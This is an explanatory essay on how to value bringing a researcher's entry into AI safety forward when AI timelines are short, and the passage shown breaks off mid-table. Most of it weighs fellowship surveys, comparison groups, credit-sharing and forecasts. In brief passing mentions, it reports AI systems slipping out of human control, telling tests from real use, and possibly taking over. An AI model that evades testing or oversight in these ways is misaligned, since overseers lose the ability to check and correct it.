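# The value of bringing forward a researcher's entry into AI safety when AI timelines are short

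## What it means to bring a researcher's start forward

AI safety is research and related work aimed at preventing severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence (AI). *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence that drew on more than 100 experts, sorts these harms into malicious use (fraud, cyberattacks, help with biological or chemical weapons), malfunctions (unreliable systems, and systems that slip out of human control) and systemic risks such as upheaval in the labour market. Researchers in the field test AI models for dangerous abilities, look for ways to make models act as people intend, and study the rules that might govern their use. Bengio and colleagues judge that present techniques for managing the risks are improving but insufficient, and that testing a model before its release has become harder because models now more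 often distinguish tests from real use.

The field is small and young. According to *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, a few dozen people worked full-time on reducing risks from advanced AI in 2017, and over a thousand did by 2025. Part of that growth came from field-building, work that brings people into a field or makes them more useful in it. MATS runs a fellowship that pairs newcomers with experienced researchers, students run reading groups at universities, and BlueDot Impact teaches courses and offers grants to people who want to leave their jobs for the field. Field-building also receives substantial funding. Bergal (2026) reports in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* that her team at the funder Coefficient Giving made over $150 million in grants in 2025. Two field-building organisations, Kairos and Constellation, estimate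 that programmes will train around 2,000 AI safety research fellows in 2026, more than the number of people who worked full-time in the field in 2025.

Some of this recruitment adds researchers who would never have entered the field, but much of it gets people to start sooner than they otherwise would. BlueDot Impact, for example, advertises its in-person programmes as being for people who have already decided to work on AI safety and want to get into the field fast. The value of getting such a person to start sooner is less obvious than the value of recruiting someone who would have spent their life doing something else, and it depends on how much time is left.

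### Transformative AI and the end of the count

In most occupations, starting two years earlier makes little difference over a forty-year career. It may make more difference in AI safety, because the period in which human research matters could be short. People in the field commonly treat the arrival of transformative AI as the end of that period. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), defined transformative AI roughly as AI that sets off a transition at least as great as the agricultural or industrial revolution.

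Karnofsky also gave a more detailed definition, under which an AI system would qualify if it could do everything human scientists do in developing a technology of that importance, or if it could perform, at about the cost of human labour, the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016. It would also qualify if it drove such a transition directly, for example as a means of surveillance or as a weapon. This is a lower bar than artificial general intelligence, a machine that could match people at any intellectual task, because a system might transform science or the economy and still be poor at many things people do well.

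The AI milestone that matters most for the value of a research career is AI that can do a scientist's work. Once such systems exist, another year of work by one person adds far less to the research that gets done, and research meant to prepare for the transition comes too late once the transition is over. The horizon here is the number of years from now until human research stops being valuable. A single end date is a starting point, but the real end is unlikely to be that sharp, since some human research could lose its value before transformative AI arrives and some could keep it for a while afterwards.

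AI timelines are estimates of when transformative AI will arrive, best expressed as probabilities spread over many years. In 2016 Karnofsky estimated at least a 10% chance that it would arrive within twenty years, and called very high uncertainty the only defensible position. Bengio and colleagues found everything from a plateau to a dramatic acceleration plausible for the years up to 2030. "Short" timelines usually means arrival within a few years.

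### Ruth and Daniel

Ruth and Daniel are two hypothetical software engineers of equal ability who complete the same fellowship this year and then begin full-time AI safety research. Ruth had already decided to enter the field, and without the fellowship she would have stayed at her firm for two more years before moving. Daniel had no such plan and would otherwise never have left his job.

Ruth and Daniel differ only in the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the programme. Daniel is an additional researcher, someone who would never have entered AI safety without the programme. Ruth would have entered anyway, but later, so the programme gave her an earlier start. The timeline below covers an invented horizon of six years and assumes that both stay in the field until transformative AI arrives.

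| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth, with the fellowship | research | research | research | research | research | research |
| Ruth, without it | other work | other work | research | research | research | research |
| **Added in Ruth's case** | one year | one year | none | none | none | none |
| Daniel, with the fellowship | research | research | research | research | research | research |
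| Daniel, without it | other work | other work | other work | other work | other work | other work |
| **Added in Daniel's case** | one year | one year | one year | one year | one year | one year |

Ruth would be doing research from the third year on even without the fellowship. The fellowship therefore adds two researcher-years from her, both at the start of the timeline. A researcher-year is one year of full-time research by one person. The fellowship's effect on Daniel lasts until the horizon.

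The case is deliberately simple. It leaves out the two years' experience that Ruth has by the third year and would otherwise have lacked, and the possibility that she holds a job someone else would have filled. It also assumes that the research does some good. 80,000 Hours mentions people who think the field's effect so far has been mostly negative, for instance by speeding up AI progress. If they are right, the same time line shows two years of harm from Ruth's work and six from Daniel's.

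Real careers are less clear-cut than either example. Bergal collected accounts from people whose work she rates highly, and several say what they would otherwise have done. Neel Nanda, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, had been fairly sure he would go into finance and nearly accepted a job at the trading firm Jane Street. His case resembles Daniel's, but he also says he was highly uncertain at the time, so he might have entered AI safety anyway. Catherine Brewer, who works on AI governance at Coefficient Giving, thinks the people around her at Oxford led her to take AI safety seriously perhaps six months sooner. Her case is like Ruth's, with a smaller gap. Her colleague Julian Hazell says he would probably have found his way into AI governance regardless, but that a grant and a fellowship made him useful much faster. He doesn't separate starting earlier from learning faster, or give a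 length of time for either. Bergal says she picked these stories to some extent, so they show the range of cases but not how common each one is.

### Why a count of recruits misleads

Suppose that the organisers of the fellowship publish the number of people they have brought into AI safety. Ruth and Daniel add one each.

People who would probably have entered the field anyway can make up most of a programme's apparent effect. In *2022 AI Alignment Course* (2024), BlueDot Impact traced the 342 people it had admitted to a course on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems act in line with human intentions. At the outset, 18 of them worked on AI safety. About two years later 123 did, more or less full-time, a rise of 105. In their original applications, 20 of the 105 had expressed no interest in such a career, and BlueDot believes that most of those 20 would not be in the field without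 the course. The other 85 had already wanted to work in AI safety and had tentative plans for getting in. BlueDot says the course helped them find good roles sooner and do better in them, but it did not estimate how much sooner. The division is rough, since people with tentative plans often fail to carry them out, and some of the 85 may not have entered the field without the course. Still, by BlueDot's own account, the course added far fewer than 105 researchers.

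One common correction makes the opposite mistake. 80,000 Hours notes that nearly 1,000 of the people BlueDot has reached now hold full-time AI safety roles. It cautiously supposes that the courses made each of them around 10% more likely to join, and so credits BlueDot with the equivalent of nearly 100 careers. This is far more careful than claiming all 1,000, and 80,000 Hours lists further complications, such as alumni who will later leave. But the method still counts whole careers, and it credits a course only for changing the chance that a person ever joins. Ruth was certain to join, so the method gives the fellowship no credit for her two years of research, while a plain headcount gives it credit for a full career. Neither accounts for when she would have joined without the fellowship.

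The available records don't give that date either. In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Christopher Clay compiled the profiles of 647 alumni of nine fellowships and found that roughly 80% were still working in AI safety. His classification was quick and partly subjective, and he asks readers to treat it as a rough indication. He leaves open what share would have entered the field without a fellowship, and says that several people who run fellowships badly want to know. Headcounts can also include the same person more than once, because 139 of the 647 had done at least one other fellowship and the organisers of each can claim them.

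Funders who compare programmes by cost per recruit will tend to favour those that select the applicants closest to entering anyway. People like Ruth, who are already looking for a way in, cost less to recruit than people like Daniel, who have to be found and persuaded. But a funder who responds by giving no credit for recruiting anyone who "would have come anyway" may also be making a mistake, if transformative AI is near and the two years gained by an earlier start are a large part of the research time anyone has left.

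Recruiters face the same problem when they choose whom to admit. An applicant with a settled plan will probably end up in the field, so admitting her improves the programme's placement figures. But the value of giving her a place depends on how long she would have taken to enter the field without it. If she would have entered within three months anyway, the place might do more for an applicant with weaker prospects and no other route in.

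The usual case for field-building is of little help to someone in Ruth's position. In what Bergal calls the naive version, someone who draws an equally talented friend into the work for the rest of the friend's life nearly doubles their lifetime impact, because the field gets "a whole additional person". That describes Daniel, but Ruth will have a career in AI safety whichever way she decides, so the value of that whole career should not affect her decision. She has to compare two years of research now with whatever she would do if she waited, which might be a degree, saving money, or useful work of another kind.

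### Relative and absolute value

All of these people need to know how much of the value of an additional researcher an earlier start provides, and how that changes when transformative AI may be near.

An earlier start has an absolute value and a relative value, which are easy to confuse. The relative value is its share of what an additional researcher would bring. As the timeline shortens, Daniel's contribution shrinks immediately, while Ruth still gains a full two years until only two years remain, so her share of his value rises. At that point their contributions are equal, because Ruth would otherwise have arrived too late to do any research. Her share grows because Daniel's total falls, and the shorter timeline alone doesn't make her two years worth more than before.

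The absolute value of starting two years earlier is the good done in those two years. Short timelines raise it only if a year of research achieves more when transformative AI is near. That is a common view, but Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* disputes it. Short timelines can also lower the absolute value while raising the relative value. With a horizon of one year, Ruth gains one year of research instead of two, and she may spend a good part of it learning the job.

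The two measures are useful for different decisions. A funder choosing between a programme for people like Ruth and one for people like Daniel needs the relative value. Ruth herself needs the absolute value, as does anyone deciding whether to spend more on recruitment rather than on the researchers already at work.

### The steps of the calculation

The calculation that follows takes Ruth's case and builds on it in this order:

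1. Estimate the date on which the person would have started without the programme.
2. Count the years of research that the earlier start adds before the horizon.
3. Weight each of those years, according to when it falls and to the person's role, ability and subject.
4. Allow for the time that a newcomer needs to become productive, and for AI systems taking over parts of the work.
5. Add or subtract the effects on other people, such as rivals for the same job, mentors who give up their time, and later recruits.
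6. Add up the results for everyone a programme reaches, and set the total against its cost.

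## Estimating when the person would have started anyway

The example of Ruth assumed that she would have started two years from now without the fellowship. With a real person, nobody knows that date, not even the person. Ruth might have moved within months if a friend had offered her a job, put it off for years after a promotion, or lost interest. An estimate therefore has to give a probability to each possible start date, and to never starting.

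Suppose that the organisers of the fellowship know less about Ruth than the original example assumed, and settle on these invented figures:

| Without the fellowship, Ruth would have started | Probability |
|---|---|
| at the same time | 30% |
| two years later | 50% |
| never | 20% |

People more often ask a yes-or-no question, such as whether she would have entered the field anyway. On these figures she probably would have (80%), so the fellowship gets no credit. But on the same figures the fellowship probably made some difference (70%), so an organiser who asks about that instead can claim credit for her whole career.

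Assigning probabilities to the possible start dates avoids having to choose one. With an invented horizon of six years, the fellowship gains six years if she would never have come (20% likely), two if she would have come two years later (50%), and none if she would have come just as soon without it (30%). The expected gain is 0.2 × 6 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.3 × 0, or 2.2 years. More than half of that comes from the 20% chance that she would never have come, so an error in that figure changes the estimate considerably. Moving ten percentage points from "two years later" to "never" adds 0.4 of a year.

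Estimating the value of an earlier start requires knowing how likely each possible start date was. If the person might never have started, the average delay is undefined. Even if they would certainly have started eventually, the average can mislead when time is short. Suppose one person would certainly have started in five years, and another had even chances of starting now or in ten years. The average delay is five years for both. Within a six-year horizon, though, a programme that starts them both today gains five years of work from the first person and an average of only three from the second, because starting after the horizon counts the same as never starting.

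The spread can also be expressed as a curve showing the probability that the person would have started by each date. Ruth's curve begins at 30%, jumps to 80% after two years and stays there. Data on groups come in the same form, as the share of a group working in the field after one year, two years and so on.

The estimate also depends on which programmes are assumed not to exist. MATS asked fellows in its winter 2023–24 programme what they would have been doing without it. One named the Astra Fellowship, a similar programme running at the same time, and said that without Astra as well, they would have been doing PhD research. This person would have started at about the same time without MATS, but later or not at all without both programmes. An organiser deciding whether to run one more fellowship needs an estimate that assumes the other programmes exist, while a funder deciding whether to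 support fellowships at all needs one that assumes they don't.

### Asking the participants

The easiest method is to ask the people who took part. MATS (2024) surveyed the alumni of its first four programmes, which ran from the winter of 2021–22 to the summer of 2023, and 72 of them (46%) replied. When asked how the fellowship had affected their publications, 10% said that a publication had come more than six months sooner, 14% said one to six months sooner, and 78% said that a publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS.

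These figures add up to 102%, so some respondents must have chosen more than one answer, and the figures can't be read as a spread of dates with most of the weight on "never". Asked about another achievement, organising two conferences, one person answered that it probably wouldn't have happened otherwise, that MATS had sped it up by less than six months, and that MATS had sped it up by more than six months. MATS also pooled "possibly" and "probably", which may stand for very different probabilities.

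The larger problem is that the question was about publications, and the most common kind was a post on the online forum LessWrong. Someone could have needed a fellowship to write a particular post and still have entered the field on the same day without the fellowship.

Another result from this survey points the other way, with 30% of respondents saying they would have taken part without a stipend. In *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (Thomas-Walters, 2026), an evaluation specialist new to AI safety argues that people this motivated are the most likely to have found their way into the research anyway. That is plausible, but the result is weak evidence about when they would have started. When MATS asked alumni who gave low figures to explain them, some mentioned savings, a job to return to, or the housing and office space that the fellowship provides. MATS also warns that alumni answer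 such questions knowing how useful the fellowship turned out to be. And a person willing to work unpaid may still need a year to find a mentor.

The question to the winter 2023–24 fellows is more useful, because MATS asked it at the start of the programme, before gratitude for a successful fellowship could affect the answers. Of the 63 fellows, who could give more than one answer, 24% said they would most likely have been doing alignment research without a mentor, 13% alignment research with one, 21% other work at a technology company, and 13% taking classes. So up to 37% would have been doing relevant research that same winter, even if some of them would have done it less well. This is a rough figure for the share of the group who would have started at the same time anyway. We can't tell from these answers when the others would have started, because someone who would have spent the winter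 at a software company might have moved into alignment research that spring, five years later, or never.

MATS ran a newer survey in the third quarter of 2025, with 123 respondents from cohorts going back to the first. MATS (2026) describes the sample as heavily skewed towards engaged and successful alumni, and advises reading the results as an upper bound on the programme's effect. The analysis covers where alumni work, what they have published and how they think the fellowship helped. The most common answers to the last question were better research or technical skills (32 respondents), a stronger CV (30), professional connections (24) and a reference from a mentor (21). These may well have helped alumni start sooner, but the analysis does not estimate how many months any of them saved.

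MATS would most need an estimate of when its participants would have started anyway. Ryan Kidd, who co-leads MATS, replied to Thomas-Walters that its main goal is to get talented people into AI safety careers as fast as possible, and that it does not aim only for placements that would never otherwise have happened. He cited the 2024 publication figures in support and said that an updated analysis was under way.

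### Case studies

An interviewer who spends an hour on one career can ask about the person's actual alternatives, such as a job offer or a degree, and about their savings. 80,000 Hours (2019) included several such accounts in its review of 2018, describing people who had changed careers after reading its articles or taking its advice. Michael Page had been working as a lawyer in order to donate part of his income. He moved into direct work on the problems he cared about and later became an adviser on AI policy at OpenAI. He estimated that 80,000 Hours caused him to make the move two years earlier, "in expectation". In a similar estimate from outside AI safety, 80,000 Hours judged that Cassidy, a doctor, would not have moved into research on biological risks at Oxford for at least several years without its help.

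Page's two years are "in expectation", so they are an average over several possibilities. They might represent a firm plan to move in two years, or a one-in-five chance of a ten-year delay and otherwise no delay. Over a long career, bringing the person's entry forward to now gains an average of two years of research in either case. If only three years remain, it gains two years under the firm plan but an average of 0.6 years under the one-in-five chance.

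Other accounts suggest that the person might never have started. Cullen had planned to go into corporate, environmental or prison law before moving into AI policy, and both Cullen and 80,000 Hours thought the move would have been quite unlikely without 80,000 Hours' advice. Caleb W, a policy adviser in the New Zealand government, came closest to describing a range of possible outcomes. In the appendix to the review, 80,000 Hours (2019) records that he put the chance of being on his current path without its help at less than 50%. He would probably have been taking a less prestigious degree or still working in government, though still aiming at the same kind of work.

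For the changes it valued most, 80,000 Hours talked to the person, wrote up what had happened, asked people in the field how promising the person was, and lowered its rating if the person did not follow through. This was sensible, but no such procedure can show how often gains of a given size occur. 80,000 Hours chose its examples from its greatest successes, so Page's two-year gain gives little idea of the typical gain among the 217 people who received its one-to-one advice that year.

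In its totals, 80,000 Hours reduced the value of each case to allow for the chance that the person would have made the change without its help. It also allowed for the chance that someone who changed because of its help would otherwise have reached an equally valuable role later. The reduction could be 80% or more for one person and 20% or less for another.

Ruth's case shows how much the correction depends on how we treat people who would have started later. There is a 30% chance that she would have started at the same time anyway and a 50% chance that she would have started later. If a later start cancels all the credit, the reduction is 80%, and she gets credit only for the chance that she would never have started. If the two years gained count, she keeps 2.2 of a possible six years, and the reduction is 63%. The difference is the value of bringing her start forward. 80,000 Hours gave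 some credit for time. It described speeding up people's transitions, and it put the median of its most highly rated changes at a year or more of additional work after correction.

### Rejected applicants as a comparison group

A programme can estimate the curve by following its near-misses for several years and noting when each one starts work in the field. These people applied at the same time as the participants but did not get in, so they experienced the alternative that participants and their advisers can only imagine. In Ruth's case, 30% of similar near-misses would be in the field immediately and 80% after two years, and the share would then stop rising.

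As of 2026, hardly anyone had estimated when people would have entered AI safety anyway. Thomas-Walters audited 17 AI safety talent programmes, including MATS, BlueDot Impact and AI Safety Camp. None had published a comparison group or any follow-up of rejected applicants, and only two had published the response rate of the survey behind their claims. Yet, by her account, all 17 score applicants numerically, reject most of them and keep their contact details.

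She proposes a regression discontinuity design, a standard method in economics and education research, which compares applicants who scored just above the admission cutoff with those who scored just below it. These applicants should be nearly alike except that some got in, so a jump in outcomes at the cutoff measures the programme's effect. As the main outcome, she suggests whether applicants are working full-time on AI safety eighteen months after the decision, which an analyst can often find on LinkedIn without a survey. Estimating how much sooner people start requires more than one date, so the analyst would need to repeat the check at, say, six months, one year, two years and three years, or use the date of each person's first job. Thomas-Walters made a similar point to Kidd, that the time to a first role is easy to observe and suits this kind of design.

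The design works only if scores near the cutoff are largely noise, and some evidence suggests they are. Thomas-Walters cites a senior researcher's ratings of 60 junior researchers, which compare early impressions with later ones. The average rating hardly changed, but the changes in individual ratings had a standard deviation of 1.37 on a ten-point scale. The two strongest performers had initially been judged "somewhat above average" and "below average".

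Most programmes would have to pool their data because their cohorts are small (12 to 16 people at LASR Labs, 30 at ARENA). MATS is larger. In summer 2026 about 2,200 people applied to it, roughly 600 reached the last stage and around 120 received offers, which leaves hundreds of near-misses. But MATS says that each mentor or group of mentors ranks its own applicants in the last stage, so there are many cutoffs, and an analyst would have to compare applicants ranked by the same mentor or group.

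A commenter who works with the training programme ML4Good objected that the design compares the fifteenth-best applicant with the sixteenth, while the organisers run the programme mainly for the best three, who may go on to have more impact than the other twelve combined. Thomas-Walters, replying to a similar point from another commenter, argued that the strongest applicants are also the most likely to enter the field without help. Both may be right. The estimate at the cutoff is the right one for deciding whether to admit ten more people, but it may be a poor guide to the value of the whole programme. Thomas-Walters's argument also suggests that the programme could bring entry forward by more for applicants near the cutoff than for the strongest ones.

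Some people argue for going further and choosing among the best applicants by lottery. Kidd resisted this because he expects human-level AI within a few years and thinks every cohort counts, and because the mentors are volunteers who want to pick their own fellows. He also pointed out that the outcomes he cares about most take six to eighteen months to appear. These are fair objections to a lottery, but they don't apply to looking up what became of applicants MATS has already turned down.

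Rejected applicants are still an imperfect guide to what accepted applicants would have done without the programme. A rejection may put someone off the field, which would make the programme look more effective than it was. Many applicants who were narrowly rejected will also join another fellowship soon afterwards. This doesn't bias an estimate of what one programme adds to the others, but it makes the programmes as a group look less useful than they are.

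### Career records

The most common data are records of where alumni work. For example, MATS reports that 61% of the fellows in one extension programme were working full-time on AI safety within five months. Such records show when people started, but the estimate also requires the date when they would have started without the programme.

Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* tried to estimate from participants' records what they would have done without the camp, which brings newcomers together in small research teams for a few weeks. The camp's organisers commissioned the assessment, and two of Arb's directors were alumni, though the main author worked independently. Arb looked up 101 people from three of the camps and found that 21 (20.8%) had published on AI or AI safety since the camp but not before. It then excluded those who already had research experience in AI or related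 fields, since they might well have published anyway, which left 8 people (7.9% of the 101).

Arb also surveyed participants. Four of 24 respondents (16.7%) called the camp pivotal, and eight more said it had nudged them but they were already heading for safety research. If the camp converted none of the non-respondents, the share falls to 4 of 249, or 1.6%. Estimates of the share who would never have entered AI safety without the camp therefore range from 1.6% to 20.8% for this one programme. Arb settled on 5 to 10%, with 70% confidence.

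Most of the people who started earlier are probably among the eight who were already on their way into AI safety. Arb gave these eight no weight because it counted only new researchers, and it did not ask how much sooner they had started. BlueDot Impact's figures for its 2022 course have the same gap. They include an estimate of how many participants would never have entered the field otherwise, but not of when the others would have.

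### Surveys of influence

The largest body of data on how people came to work on AI risk comes from two surveys by Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy. In 2020 it invited 242 people whose careers it and its advisers thought especially promising, in AI safety and a few neighbouring fields, and paid each of them $200 for a questionnaire that took perhaps three hours. 217 replied. 80,000 Hours notes that the second, larger survey, from 2023, has no public version, but Coefficient Giving has released some results. Of 329 respondents, 60% said that one of the four most important influences on their careers was a programme or organisation that Coefficient Giving's field-building team was funding. A quarter named a university group, 20% named 80,000 Hours, and 2% named MATS.

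These impressive figures are good evidence that such programmes reach people who go on to do valued work, but they don't show how much earlier those people started as a result. Ruth could truthfully put the fellowship among her top four influences whether it brought her start forward by two months or two years, or whether she would never have started without it. An influence can also matter a great deal and still be replaceable. For example, a student who joined a university group might otherwise have met the same ideas in a book a term later. A place in the top four also depends on the person's other influences, so someone whose parents and best friend all work in the field might leave out a fellowship that brought their start forward by three years.

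The 2020 scoring system does not help estimate when someone would have started anyway. Open Philanthropy gave one point to an influence that "slightly helped", three to one that "helped" and ten to one that "helped a lot", and subtracted the same amounts for hindrance. A score of ten does not mean the influence brought the person's entry forward by ten times as many months as a score of one. The questionnaire included a question about whether another event would have had a similar effect, but none of the four published measures of impact uses the answers.

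On average, respondents to the 2020 survey first heard of the ideas behind this work in 2015, and they often became seriously involved two to four years after hearing of them. That delay is a rough guide for someone who has only just come across AI safety. Ruth had already decided to move, so hers should be shorter. However, many respondents had help from the programmes the survey was meant to assess, and some would have taken longer without it.

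### Errors and which way they push

Flattering self-reports overstate how much sooner a programme got people started and how likely they were never to have started without it. People who enjoyed a programme want to speak well of it, especially to the organisation that paid for it. In the 2020 survey, for example, Open Philanthropy came first or second when respondents chose from a list of organisations that might have influenced them, but thirteenth or fifteenth when they named influences unprompted. Open Philanthropy was running the survey and could see who had written each answer. The report on the survey suggests that some people, asked whether an organisation had helped them, may have answered the easier question of whether they liked it. The error shows up as a gap between answers to differently worded questions, or between answers and records, as in Arb's 16.7% against 7.9%. Pride could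 bias answers the other way, since some people will prefer to think they would have managed by themselves.

A low response rate usually biases the results in the same direction as flattery, because alumni who have left the field are less likely to reply. In the 2024 MATS survey, 10% of respondents reported a gain of more than six months, and 54% of alumni did not respond. If none of the non-respondents had such a gain, the true share is about 5%, and if all of them did, it is about 59%. Neither extreme is likely, but publishing the response rate lets readers calculate the range. A programme can narrow it by looking up the careers of non-respondents.

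A high response rate does not remove selection bias if the people invited were already a selected group. Nearly 90% of those invited answered the 2020 survey, but Rose's *Introduction & Takeaways* describes it as primarily data about success stories. The survey has little data on people who started towards this kind of work and turned away, or who could have entered it but never did.

When several programmes claim credit for the same person, their combined claims can be too high or too low. 80,000 Hours gives the example of Sally, an invented person whose career change is worth 50 units. One group spends 49 hours helping her and another spends one hour. If she needed both, each can correctly say that the change would not have happened without it. Each then claims all 50 units, for a total of 100. If either group's help would have been enough, neither made the difference, and together they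 claim nothing. 80,000 Hours admits that it found no better system for assigning credit.

Apollo Research, which tests AI models, is an example of overlapping claims. Kidd quotes its founder, Marius Hobbhahn, as saying that it would not exist without MATS, and Arb Research lists it among the projects that AI Safety Camp participants later started with people they had met there. Both claims may be true, and such overlap seems to be common. In 80,000 Hours' 2022 user survey, 59% of respondents said that the Centre for Effective Altruism, another organisation that encourages people into this kind of career, had also influenced their plans.

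The same problem arises with dates. Suppose that without her fellowship Ruth would have joined a rival one six months later, and that without either she would have started two years later. Her fellowship gets credit for six months, and the rival, which she never attended, gets none, yet together they brought her start forward by two years. A funder who adds up the separate credits will therefore undervalue programmes that can replace each other, and overvalue a series of programmes that were each necessary. In its survey, Open Philanthropy avoided double counting by splitting the credit, usually equally, when a respondent named two influences at once. This keeps the total right, but the equal split is a convention and doesn't estimate what would have happened without either influence. The only reliable check is to estimate when the person would have started without any of the programmes,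 and make sure that the shares add up to no more than the time gained.

Older estimates of how long people would otherwise take to enter AI safety are now too high because interest in AI has grown. Someone who would have needed several years to come across the field in 2018 may now read about it in the news every week. MATS had 429 applicants for its winter 2023–24 programme and about 2,200 for its summer 2026 programme. Part of the increase reflects its own growth and reputation, but part is probably interest that would exist without it. Comparing the same people before and after a course wrongly attributes the effect of this trend to the course. A comparison group of people who did not get in would reveal the trend, since they would also be entering the field in growing numbers.

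However, more interest does not necessarily lead to earlier starts. MATS accepted 15% of its applicants in 2023–24 and 5–6% in 2026. A person may decide to enter the field sooner than they would have in 2018, but then wait longer for a place.

### Asking for the date in advance

Programmes could collect a much better estimate at almost no cost by asking applicants, when they apply, how likely they think they are to be doing full-time AI safety research in six months, one year, two years and five years if the programme turns them down. For someone like Ruth, the answers would give her own estimate of the curve before gratitude for the programme could bias it.

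Organisers can check these forecasts against what happens to the applicants they turn down. If those applicants gave themselves on average a 40% chance of being in the field after a year, and only 25% are, the organisers can lower the forecasts of the people they admitted accordingly. The admitted group may differ in ability, so the correction should come mainly from applicants who were narrowly rejected. Applicants may also distort their answers if they think that having or lacking a settled plan will help them get in. The organisers can avoid this by hiding the answers from whoever makes the decision and telling applicants that they do so.

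## Counting the years gained before transformative AI arrives

For simplicity, the arithmetic so far has used an invented horizon of six years. To replace it, an evaluator has to choose the event that ends the count and find out when forecasters expect it. Forecasters disagree widely, so the calculation has to use a range of dates.

### Which event ends the count

People use "AI timelines" to mean the time until any of several events. Mowshowitz (2026) lists six in *Quickly, There's No Time*, from the development of a system with particular abilities to the death of everyone on Earth. A count of research years could plausibly end at any of three events.

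The earliest cutoff is probably the automation of AI research. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, calls the system that would achieve this a superhuman AI researcher. It arrives, roughly, when a company would rather do its research with AI and no human researchers than with the world's best researchers and no AI. This definition compares AI alone with people alone, so people who direct or check the AI researchers could still add something afterwards. It also covers only AI research, so someone who advises a government on AI law might stay useful for longer than Ruth, an engineer.

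A later event is top-expert-dominating AI, the group's term for AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually every task. After that, people would do hardly any research better than AI, in policy or any other field.

The third candidate is the point of no return, after which human decisions can no longer change how things turn out. It depends on who is in control as well as on what AI systems can do. It might come before AI beats experts at everything if a company lost control of its systems early, or well after if people kept control and used AI researchers carefully.

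In principle, the count should run to the point of no return, because research has no value once it can't change the outcome. That point is the hardest of the three endpoints to forecast, since no benchmark would show that we had passed it. Mowshowitz thinks humanity could pass it in 2027 but probably won't, while he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher that year at a little under 50%.

In *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord uses the looser threshold of AI that can cause civilisation-scale changes. His examples are AI that could take over from humanity if its aims were wrong, AI that has made half of all people permanently unemployable, and AI that has doubled the global rate of technological progress. He chose the threshold with careers in mind, because plans whose benefits come after it are likely to face severe disruption.

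The choice of event affects Ruth less than Daniel. Suppose, for illustration, that AI automates AI research in four years and the point of no return comes in six. Counting to the later event adds two years of research for Daniel but none for Ruth, since the fellowship adds her first two years either way. If the events instead came in one and two years, counting to the later one would double the gain for both researchers.

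Research also takes time to have an effect. Ord reckons that a book needs about five years from the first plan to real influence, while the results of testing a new model might reach the company that built it within weeks. The count should therefore stop early enough before transformative AI arrives for the person's results to reach someone who could use them. If that takes six months and transformative AI is three years away, the person has two and a half years to do useful research.

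In the formulas below, T is the number of years left after this subtraction. The formulas count each of those years in full, although AI will take over parts of the work before the end of that period.

### Where forecasts stood at the end of 2026

The AI Futures Project sharply shortened its forecasts on 10 November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote that they all now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately and substantially slows development. They put the chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 at 35–65%. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had the group's shortest timelines, had given the superhuman AI researcher only even odds of arriving before 2029.

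Their main reason was a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI's help. Even Kokotajlo's version of their August model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%.

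They then estimated the date in several ways. Simple extrapolations of recent trends gave dates from July 2027 to the middle of 2028. Their full model gave a median of February 2027 when they kept only the simulated histories that matched METR's estimate, and a later date when they also required the speed-up in May to have been small. They published quickly and warned that the modelling might contain errors, though they thought these were very unlikely to overturn the conclusions.

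Others besides the AI Futures Project expected AI this soon. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported that experts think superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027. Mowshowitz thinks the recent moves towards shorter timelines are in the right direction and that many of them should have come months earlier. But he worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome rather than just a possibility. He would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to a superhuman AI researcher existed by the end of 2028.

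Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, had largely endorsed METR's findings but grew less comfortable with the conclusions people drew from them. He notes that the report is evidence only about the automation of AI research. People with longer timelines usually accept that AI may automate AI research but argue that the next step will be slow, for instance because AI companies would need to collect data in fields far from their own. Tadepalli finds this bottleneck plausible but isn't sure of it. If it exists, the first two candidate events could be many years apart, and the choice between them would matter a great deal to Daniel.

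Ord's forecast is much later, with a median of 2038 and an 80% chance that transformative AI arrives between 3 and 100 years from now. He published it in March, before the METR report, so he may since have moved it earlier. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert gave even odds that by 2030 AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. Superforecasters, who have exceptional forecasting records, gave a median of 2028, and the public gave 2037. Someone who expects that milestone in 2030 presumably expects transformative AI some time later.

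Forecasters who expected slower AI progress have a poor recent record. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress and found that superforecasters and the public underestimated it most. Experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. This is a reason to shift a slow forecast earlier. It is weaker evidence about when transformative AI will arrive, because a forecaster can underestimate progress on benchmarks and still be right that the world will take years to change.

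Forecasts can also shift a long way in a few months. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their timelines had become only slightly shorter, and the large change came three months later. Forecasts have moved in both directions. Ord notes that between 2023 and early 2026 Kokotajlo's timelines lengthened, while those of Ege Erdil, a well-known proponent of long timelines, shortened. An organiser who estimated a fellowship's value in August should therefore redo the calculation before admitting the next cohort.

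### If the date were known

Suppose that transformative AI arrives in T years and research after that does not count. A person who would otherwise have started in c years starts now because of the programme. They do T years of research instead of T − c, or instead of none if c is greater than T, so the programme adds the smaller of c and T years. If they would never have entered the field without the programme, it adds all T years.

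For Ruth c is two, so her gain is two years unless less than two years remain:

| Years until research stops counting (T) | Years added by Ruth | Years added by Daniel | Ruth's share of Daniel's value |
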